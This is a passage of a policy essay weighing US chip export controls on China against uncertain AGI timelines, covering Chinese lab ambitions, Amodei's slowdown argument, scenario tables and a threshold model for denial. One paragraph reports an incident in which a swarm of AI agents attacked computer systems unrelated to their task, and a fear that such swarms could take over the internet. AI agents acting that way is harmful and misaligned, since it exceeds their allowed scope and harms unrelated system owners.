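China's laboratories are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek was aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was his company's main goal in AI. But they have far less to spend than their American rivals. Brookings puts Alibaba's planned investment in AI at more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion in 2025 alone.

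Chinese AI laboratories are also short of chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice president at Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called the shortage of chips and computing power "the most severe problem". It also reports Liang's estimate that American restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Kyle Chan said in April 2026 testimony to a House committee that the laboratories had turned to better algorithms and engineering to keep pace.

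Chinese companies want to reach the frontier but lack the chips, and the government could let more chips in but has chosen not to. That looks more like the "fast follow" strategy of copying American advances, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to China, than like a race. Chinese companies also keep publishing the weights of their best models, which anyone can download, including the Pentagon. If Beijing thought that the first AGI would bring a decisive advantage, it would have a strong reason to stop them from doing so.

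None of this refutes the denial argument, which depends more on what China could do than on what it now intends. A follower five months behind would still get AGI five months later. Brookings notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defense, and Beijing could change its mind about the H200s as soon as AGI looked close. China's present aims matter more to whether the controls are provoking a race and whether the two governments could agree to slow down.

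### The counterstrategy that CSIS expects

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas of CSIS considers how a Chinese planner might get around the country's shortage of chips. He argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match its American rivals. He expects Beijing to concentrate authority, pool its computing power, hide what it is doing, and look for technical approaches that avoid the chokepoints.

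In 2023 Beijing created a Central Science and Technology Commission near the top of the Communist Party. Its head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, also leads the group that directs funding to chip research and approves mergers.

There is less sign that China is concentrating its computing power for a sprint in AI development. The government's network for pooling computing power was supposed to deliver more than 300 exaflops by 2025. Using Harithas's figure of 4 petaflops per H100, that equals about 75,000 H100s for the whole country, roughly the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data center alone. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance still compete with one another for scarce chips, whereas a government preparing for a sprint would presumably have picked one of them.

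Harithas suspects that the 300-exaflop target was a feint. He suggests that China could hide large clusters at aluminum smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where heavy electricity use attracts no attention, and that Washington might learn of a breakthrough one to two years late. He may be right, but his account is hard to test, because a lack of visible activity could mean either that China is hiding its efforts or that it isn't making any. The best evidence is therefore behavior that would set back a secret AGI effort. China left the approved H200s in Hong Kong, which a government secretly assembling chips for AGI would be unlikely to do.

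The technical routes he lists include chips that imitate the brain, new materials such as graphene, training spread over several data centers, and algorithms that need less compute. Most of these would take many years to produce results, so they suit a planner who expects a long contest better than one who expects AGI in 2027.

### The objection that denial creates the race

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, argued in The Cairo Review in 2025 that the AI arms race was becoming a "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his account, American officials withheld chips from China because they had come to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. Chinese officials know of this belief, so they have reason to fear an American AGI even if they had not been racing to build one themselves.

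Triolo expects the danger to grow as AGI gets closer. The American and Chinese governments might each choose one or two companies, give them the best chips and treat the other side's laboratories as targets. Neither government would know how far the other had progressed. He fears that this uncertainty could lead to cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centers, or to Chinese action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips for American AI. Bauschard cites a similar warning from FP Analytics in March 2025 and adds that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window", which implies that more effective controls would be more dangerous.

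The export controls probably made China's chip program bigger and more urgent, although they didn't start it. Supporters of the controls reply that the program is older than the controls, and the first state chip fund dates from 2014. But the third fund, created in May 2024, is about as large as the first two combined, and Beijing created the commission under Ding after the controls began. Chan also describes China as trying to localize nearly every part of the chip supply chain in the face of American controls.

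Triolo seems to be right that the controls changed Beijing's behavior, but so far they seem to have sped up a push for self-sufficiency in chips, not a race to AGI. In 2025 and 2026 Beijing discouraged purchases of American chips to build up Chinese suppliers, giving up compute in the short term to be less dependent later. That push has slowed China's progress toward AGI.

### Amodei's case that caution depends on the controls

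Triolo also points out that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". When Amodei was asked in the ChinaTalk interview of February 2025 how he could now support export controls, he said the two positions weren't really opposed. He argued that if the two countries were evenly matched, each would have sound economic and military reasons to keep going, and nothing would stop either of them.

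In September 2026 he turned this into an argument for slowing down. Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI was increasingly building AI, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He didn't want companies to stop training models, but he did want them to take the time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm it. The argument connects this to chips in five premises:

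1. AI is improving faster than developers can make it safe, and an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.
2. A Chinese lead would be a grave danger, because Chinese developers would run the risks that American ones were avoiding and China could come to dominate democracies militarily.
3. American companies can therefore slow down only by the length of their lead.
4. Export controls lengthen that lead.
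5. American companies will spend the extra time on safety.

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Someone could accept all five premises without believing that the first country to reach AGI wins for good. They need only believe that falling behind would be dangerous.

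Bauschard sees a contradiction in the second premise, because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control yet assumes that a Chinese AI would remain a weapon under the Chinese state's control. Amodei could answer that either outcome would be bad. But if the systems are hard to control, they threaten China too, which gives Beijing its own reason for caution whichever country is ahead.

### How much time the lead would buy

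Under the third premise, the size of the American lead limits how much extra time a slowdown can provide for safety work. Suppose American models are nine months ahead and American companies cut their pace to half that of Chinese ones. After 18 months, the Americans have made nine months of progress and the Chinese 18, which eliminates the lead. If the Americans cut their pace to a quarter, the lead lasts 12 months. In both cases they gain nine months for safety work compared with going at full speed, but the gentler slowdown spreads those months over a longer period.

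Epoch AI's scores implied a gap of roughly nine months in mid-November 2026, and Amodei wants a year or two. Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic, estimating that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If that is right, the United States could already accommodate much of the delay without new controls. The Institute for Progress, however, estimates that the same advantage gives a lead of only eight months.

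*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a follower has less to copy when the leader slows down. If that is right, the budget could also be larger than it looks.

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that slowing down simply helps China. This would be true if American companies slowed down for longer than their lead over China allows, which they could easily do by accident because estimates of that lead differ by several months.

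The fourth premise has a timing problem. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei as expecting his measures to widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", or by 2029 to 2031. But he fears a disaster within 6 to 12 months, and a new control on chip sales probably takes at least a year to affect new models. A limit on rented chips can work faster. Even so, the most urgent part of the slowdown would have to use up some of the existing lead, and new controls would allow for caution mainly from 2028 on.

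In November Amodei called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support one if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. So the controls can allow a limited slowdown, but anything longer needs Beijing's agreement.

### Whether a larger lead would make Beijing readier to agree

Amodei's theory of how to get that agreement comes from a 2024 essay, which Triolo quotes. A coalition of democracies would pull ahead and isolate its adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". China has more reason to accept limits on everyone if it is losing than if it is level and might hope to win.

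China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, told the Global Times, a state newspaper, that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Xiang would probably object to any American controls, but American writers share part of his worry. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that Beijing won't sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose threatening to throttle China's access to technology as a way to get a deal that slows AI development in both countries.

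Threatening to restrict chips gives Beijing a reason to agree to a safety deal only if agreeing would prevent the restrictions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", so China would get a safer world from the deal but no more chips. To build trust, Triolo suggests that Washington relax its limits on hardware for running models.

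Washington has something to bargain with. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged after the May summit that Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. Beijing has shown little enthusiasm for the H200, which suggests that it would concede little in exchange for older chips, but it might concede more for chipmaking equipment or rented computing power.

### The incident channel of September 2026

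In July 2026, Reuters reported plans for AI talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Triolo expected them to cover basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two sides using different terms, with a White House statement about "super intelligence" and a Chinese one about AI.

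Most of the controls were still in force when the two sides reached this agreement, which counts against Triolo's claim that they would go on blocking progress on safety. The commerce ministry's attack on Amodei less than two weeks earlier didn't prevent the agreement either. But the agreement doesn't support Amodei's theory. It came two months after Kimi K3 had cut the American lead to about four months, so Beijing didn't need to be far behind before it would talk.

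The agreement to set up an alert channel doesn't require either government to slow AI development, limit a model or let in inspectors. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A country can want warning of a runaway AI whether it is ahead, behind or level, so its support for the channel is weak evidence of whether it would accept a limit on training.

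*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi gave up nothing by making his remark. But Trump wanted to protect the American lead, whereas Amodei's argument requires the United States to use it up by developing AI more slowly.

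The controls could also make a later agreement harder to verify if chips are smuggled past them. To verify a freeze, inspectors would need to know where China's large clusters are, but smuggled chips leave no reliable records, and a company that holds them has a strong reason to hide them. Closing the smuggling routes would reduce this problem.

### Whether American companies would spend the lead on safety

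Anthropic has done some of what Amodei asks of others. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's, and he says the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. In September 2025, for example, it decided to refuse customers anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, a decision Chhabra (2025) described to the Senate. This shows that Anthropic is willing to lose sales over China, but it doesn't show that the company is willing to release models more slowly.

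Dave Karpf doubts that the caution would survive a conflict with business. In Tech Policy Press' *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public in November. Karpf also expects evaluators without government authority to be too weak, because the company they examine might later hire them at several times their pay. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Mok, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, 2026).

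Even a well-intentioned American company would have trouble using the country's lead over China to slow down for safety, because its domestic rivals could overtake it. American companies as a group may be nine months ahead of China, but in November OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level. If Anthropic alone had waited nine months for safety's sake, OpenAI would have passed it almost at once. Widening the lead over China doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since companies without a close foreign rival can concentrate on beating each other.

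The second step of Amodei's plan is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, though he concedes that some of this is legally difficult without government help. In November he outlined a law that would require embedded evaluators and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Without such a law, or a binding agreement among the companies, the export controls would give the United States more time but would not ensure that anyone used it for safety.

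## Choosing a chip policy without knowing when AGI will arrive

Officials have to decide which chips China may buy before anyone can know whether the forecasts of AGI by 2027 or 2030 are right. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, proposes a way to choose without relying on a single forecast.

They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether catching up with a breakthrough will be hard or easy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to copy what others invent. Two answers to each question give eight combinations. They give no explicit advice on chip controls for three of the combinations, so the entries marked with an asterisk are inferred from the rest of the essay.

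| Superintelligence? | Catching up | China | What follows for chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Racing | Tighten them as far as Washington can enforce, across the whole chip supply chain |
| Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect compute and model weights, and share access selectively with allies |
| Yes | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy time |
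| Yes | Easy | Not racing | Perhaps a way to prolong a brief American lead* |
| No | Hard | Racing | Keep them, but don't let them hinder American sales to other countries |
| No | Hard | Not racing | Keep critical technology at home, with little urgency* |
| No | Easy | Racing | Little benefit, and possibly some harm to American sales abroad |
| No | Easy | Not racing | Little reason to have them* |

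In this framework, the difficulty of catching up matters at least as much to chip policy as superintelligence, which Brookings treated as the deciding question. Controls remain valuable without superintelligence if catching up is hard, and they lose much of their value if catching up is easy, even with superintelligence.

None of the three questions is about when superintelligence will arrive. The date matters mainly because it affects how hard it will be to catch up. A Chinese company trying to copy an American breakthrough in 2029 would probably be short of chips, while one trying the same in 2040 might have all the Chinese chips it needed.

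### When superintelligence arrives but controls help little

If superintelligence is possible and China can easily catch up, the value of chip controls depends on why catching up is easy. Sullivan and Feldman think the controls would be "essentially useless" if China had built a good enough supply of its own chips. If Chinese companies were catching up through distillation, theft or the spread of new methods, the controls could still slow those companies down, but the case for the controls would be weaker.

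China doesn't have that supply yet. Copying is a more serious possibility because distillation already helps Chinese models stay close to American ones. Someone could therefore expect superintelligence by 2029 and still think stopping distillation and theft is more urgent than tightening chip controls.

Sullivan and Feldman would also put much more effort into defending computer networks, infrastructure and public health against AI that other countries and criminals would soon have. They would keep American laboratories racing, because even a short period when only a rival had superintelligence would be dangerous.

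The US government has already tried controlling models directly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a license before Anthropic could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. On June 26, a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for the more specialized model. International access to the more widely used model resumed on July 1 with tighter safeguards. This kind of control can hinder distillation immediately, but it also cuts off allies and paying customers.

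If China isn't racing, the United States would briefly be alone at the frontier, and could use that time to strengthen its defenses or try to stop others from following. Sullivan and Feldman think the argument for holding back would then be stronger, though China might be racing in secret. Beijing's reluctance to import H200s fits this case better than a race. Denying chips to a government that doesn't want many achieves little at first. But if Beijing changed its mind, China would have to start with the chips it already had, and the controls would matter a great deal for a year or two.

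### A threshold for denial

A simple rule helps to separate disagreements about dates from disagreements about what is at stake. Suppose that the only choice is whether to deny China advanced chips, and define three quantities:

- *p* is the chance that AGI arrives before China can make enough good chips to build it and use it widely.
- *B* is how much better off denial leaves the United States if that happens.
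- *C* is how much worse off denial leaves the United States if Chinese chips suffice first.

The expected gain from denial is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is positive when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the harm of treating a healthy one. Multiplying top and bottom by *H* gives *H*/(*B* + *H*). The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, so any unit works as long as both are measured in it.

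For chip controls, *C* includes lost sales, a stronger Chinese chip industry and perhaps a greater risk of war over Taiwan. Lost sales may be the smallest of these while chips are scarce and other buyers are waiting. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes SemiAnalysis as finding that American makers of chipmaking equipment replaced their lost Chinese business within a few quarters.

In an example with invented values, two officials both put *p* at 40 percent. One expects a lead in AGI to last and thinks the controls do little harm. The other expects the lead to last only months and worries more that the controls will help Huawei.

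| | Expects a lasting lead | Expects a lead of months |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit *B* | 90 | 20 |
| Cost *C* | 10 | 30 |
| Denial pays if *p* is above | 10% | 60% |
| Expected gain at *p* = 40% | 0.4 × 90 − 0.6 × 10 = +30 | 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 30 = −10 |

The officials disagree about policy even though they agree about AGI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a reason to side with the second official. It argues that AGI would be a changing set of technologies that competitors could replicate, so denying them compute wouldn't preserve a lead.

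People can also agree about policy while disagreeing about AGI. The first official would support denial whether *p* was 15 percent or 80 percent, so a better forecast would probably not change that official's mind, but evidence that rivals quickly copy each breakthrough might.

### Trying the rule on published forecasts

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for a wide range of dates. He points out that even Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, does this. In early 2026 Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work, but he gave it only a 27 percent chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after 2050. Ord's median for AI that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress is 2038, and he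 gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term. The forecast gives a 28 percent chance that AGI arrives before January 2029, 35 percent in the next term, 13 percent in the term after that and 24 percent later. If Chinese chips suffice from January 2033, Kokotajlo's *p* is 28 + 35 = 63 percent. Ord's is roughly 28 percent, assuming that his probability rises steadily between 2031 and 2038. The official who expects a lasting lead would deny chips on either forecast. The other official would deny them only on Kokotajlo's forecast, and by a narrow margin.

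For a new control, however, *p* should exclude AGI that arrives before the control affects new Chinese models. By Erich Grunewald's estimates, that takes one to two and a half years. Suppose a control imposed in December 2026 would neither help nor do harm if AGI arrived before January 2029. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the control then has a 35 percent chance of helping and a 37 percent chance of doing harm. The second official's expected gain is 0.35 × 20 − 0.37 × 30, or about −4, so the official should now oppose the new control.

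A very short timeline can therefore be a better reason to keep old controls than to add new ones. This example exaggerates the point somewhat, because a control has some effects before it affects new models.

### Four policies on short and long timelines

Washington has more options than denying chips or not.

| Policy | AGI by about 2030 | AGI in 2035 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Deny chips to China, sell to partners under conditions | Best chance of a large compute gap when it matters | Lost sales in China and perhaps a stronger Huawei |
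| Control chipmaking equipment only | China can buy the chips it needs, and the control works too late | Chinese factories may stay behind while American firms keep customers |
| Sell China older chips | A smaller compute gap, depending on how many chips | Some revenue, and perhaps some lasting ties to American software |
| Sell freely | The smallest compute gap | The most revenue, but little say over how buyers use the chips |

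In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) chooses the first policy. He calls loosening chip controls a voluntary surrender of a decisive advantage, but he also wants American diplomats to help sell chips and cloud services around the world. His case doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, because he expects the technological contest with China to continue indefinitely. He also denies that the controls have backfired.

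Jake Sullivan is defending a policy he helped to make as President Biden's national security adviser. Ord is less sure of the policy. He writes that the White House considered the risk of speeding up China's chip industry when it drafted the controls, but was thinking of shorter timelines. By 2035, Chinese companies will have had 13 years to improve. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working toward more than 70 percent self-sufficiency. It also quotes an expert who says that the controls still impose a large cost on Chinese AI, despite smuggling. Both can be true, in which case *B* and *C* would both be large.

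Ben Thompson's proposal to control only chipmaking equipment is nearly the opposite bet. But Washington can combine equipment controls with any policy on finished chips, including Sullivan's.

Selling China older chips is a compromise, and its effect depends mostly on how many are sold. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) accept that the administration wants to export chips and look for a safer way to do it. They estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much AI compute as China, and that the January 2026 rule could allow sales of up to two million H200s. They would limit exports to chips no better than those China already makes in commercial quantities, and stop sales when the ratio of American to Chinese compute fell below about 8 or 9 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has proposed a floor of 10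 to 1.

If the present ratio is 10 to 1, a floor of 8.5 to 1 would let China add only about 18 percent to its compute at first. The allowance would grow with American compute, so the policy wouldn't depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. It would still require a good estimate of China's compute, which is hard to get. The administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

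Free sales do worst if AGI comes soon. On a long timeline they bring in the most money, but they may not bring lasting influence. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* notes that a country with Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's 5G software, whereas a buyer of American AI chips can run any model on them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the United States and China about equal odds of being in front in a scenario where AI research isn't fully automated until 2045. If so, none of the four policies could guarantee an American lead then, and the revenue from selling would matter more.

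### Measures that suit both timelines

Equipment controls are a reasonable hedge in case AGI takes until 2035. They cost equipment makers revenue from China, which accounted for 29 percent of ASML's sales in 2023, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. They also encourage Chinese companies to build their own machines.

Selling chips to partners under security conditions also makes sense on both timelines. If AGI is near, the conditions make it harder for China to get the chips, and if it isn't, the sales build a market before Huawei has many chips to export. The policy works less well while chips are scarce.

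Tracking down smuggled chips helps enforce any limit on sales, whether zero or two million. Protecting model weights is also useful in most of the eight combinations, though Sullivan and Feldman see little point in secrecy if AI levels off and anyone can copy it.

The policies differ most over finished chips for China. The fewer drawbacks those four measures have, the easier it is for an official to adopt all of them now and limit the argument about AGI to the decision on finished chips.

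### Which choices are hard to take back

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to test each policy against the future they think most likely, then prefer policies that would also work in other futures or that they could reverse. By that test, renting chips to China looks better than selling them. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) says that chips sold to China are "gone forever", while an American cloud company can shut off a customer's access at any time. Just Security also expects rented computing power, models and applications to give more lasting leverage than chip sales, because Chinese companies are developing software that works on both American and Chinese chips.

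Renting isn't fully reversible either, because a company that loses access keeps the weights of any model it has already trained. But it can't keep using the chips to run that model for millions of customers or to train the next one.

If AGI arrives in 2028, nobody can undo today's chip sales in time. If it arrives in 2038, those chips will have been obsolete for years, and only the sales' effects on China's factories will last. Sales of advanced chipmaking machines are even harder to undo.

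Denying China chips also has irreversible effects. Washington can lift a ban quickly, but Huawei's engineers will keep what they learned while it was in force. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that once China can make the best chips itself, its dependence on Taiwan may be impossible to restore. This concern deserves more weight if the controls have caused much of China's progress.

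Waiting can also close off options. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes safeguards built into chips, such as meters that record how much computing a chip has done. These safeguards would take years to develop, and they depend on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips. If officials waited until AGI was clearly close, there might be no time to develop them.

A temporary ban, such as the one on Blackwell sales in the AI Overwatch Act, is one way to keep chip policy open to revision. When Congress reconsidered the ban after 18 months or more, it would know whether the forecasts for 2027 had come true. Senator Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

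Too much flexibility also creates problems for partner countries, however. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's reversals make it hard for partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. A partner deciding whether to build a factory or data center needs to know what the rules will be in five years. Officials could give partners stable terms and keep their flexibility for sales to China.

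### Guesswork, middle cases and feedback

The eight combinations leave out many intermediate cases. For example, AI might become good enough to automate most hacking but not most research, and China might invest just enough to stay close behind. Sullivan and Feldman accept this and suggest treating each question as a matter of probability. The threshold has the same weakness, because the benefit of denial will shrink gradually as Chinese chips improve, rather than disappear on a particular day. An official who wanted more precision could estimate that benefit year by year.

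The probabilities are also guesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that some well-known forecasts assume that AGI will follow once computers match the brain's capacity, which nobody has demonstrated. One of them, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, put the median date at about 2050. Ord notes that within five years the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five.

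This is a good reason not to take a figure like 63 percent literally. But an official only has to judge whether *p* is above the threshold, which is easy if the threshold is 10 percent and hard if it is 60. Uncertainty is also no reason for officials to pick the date they like best. Ord compares officials who do this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

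A subtler mistake is to count the same doubt twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that their usual threshold fails when doctors define a disease by the very outcome that the treatment should prevent. People make a similar mistake about chips if they define AGI as AI that brings a decisive advantage. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that AI will match people at nearly all mental work before Chinese chips suffice, and a one-in-three chance that denial then has a benefit of 90, and otherwise none. The doubt about the benefit can lower the benefit, giving 0.6 × 30 = 18, or lower the probability, giving 0.2 × 90 = 18. Counting it in both gives 0.2 × 30 = 6, and leaving it out of both gives 0.6 × 90 = 54.

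Policy can also change the probabilities. If denial brings the date when Chinese chips suffice forward from 2037 to 2033, Kokotajlo's *p* falls from 76 percent to 63, and Ord's from about 45 percent to 28. The lower figures are the right ones for judging denial, because its benefit would end in 2033. The correction matters more to Ord than to Kokotajlo, who thinks AGI will probably arrive before either date.

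*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very loose ones let the rival evade them. The best controls in the model fall between these extremes, with costs that the regulated companies can bear. This suggests that *p*, *B* and *C* all depend on how strict the controls are, though it doesn't give an exact limit for chip sales.

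China's decision to race may also depend on American policy. Sullivan and Feldman expect Beijing to base that decision partly on how fast AI seems to be advancing and how hard it would be to catch up. Tight controls could therefore discourage a race by making it look unwinnable, though they could also provoke one, as Paul Triolo fears.
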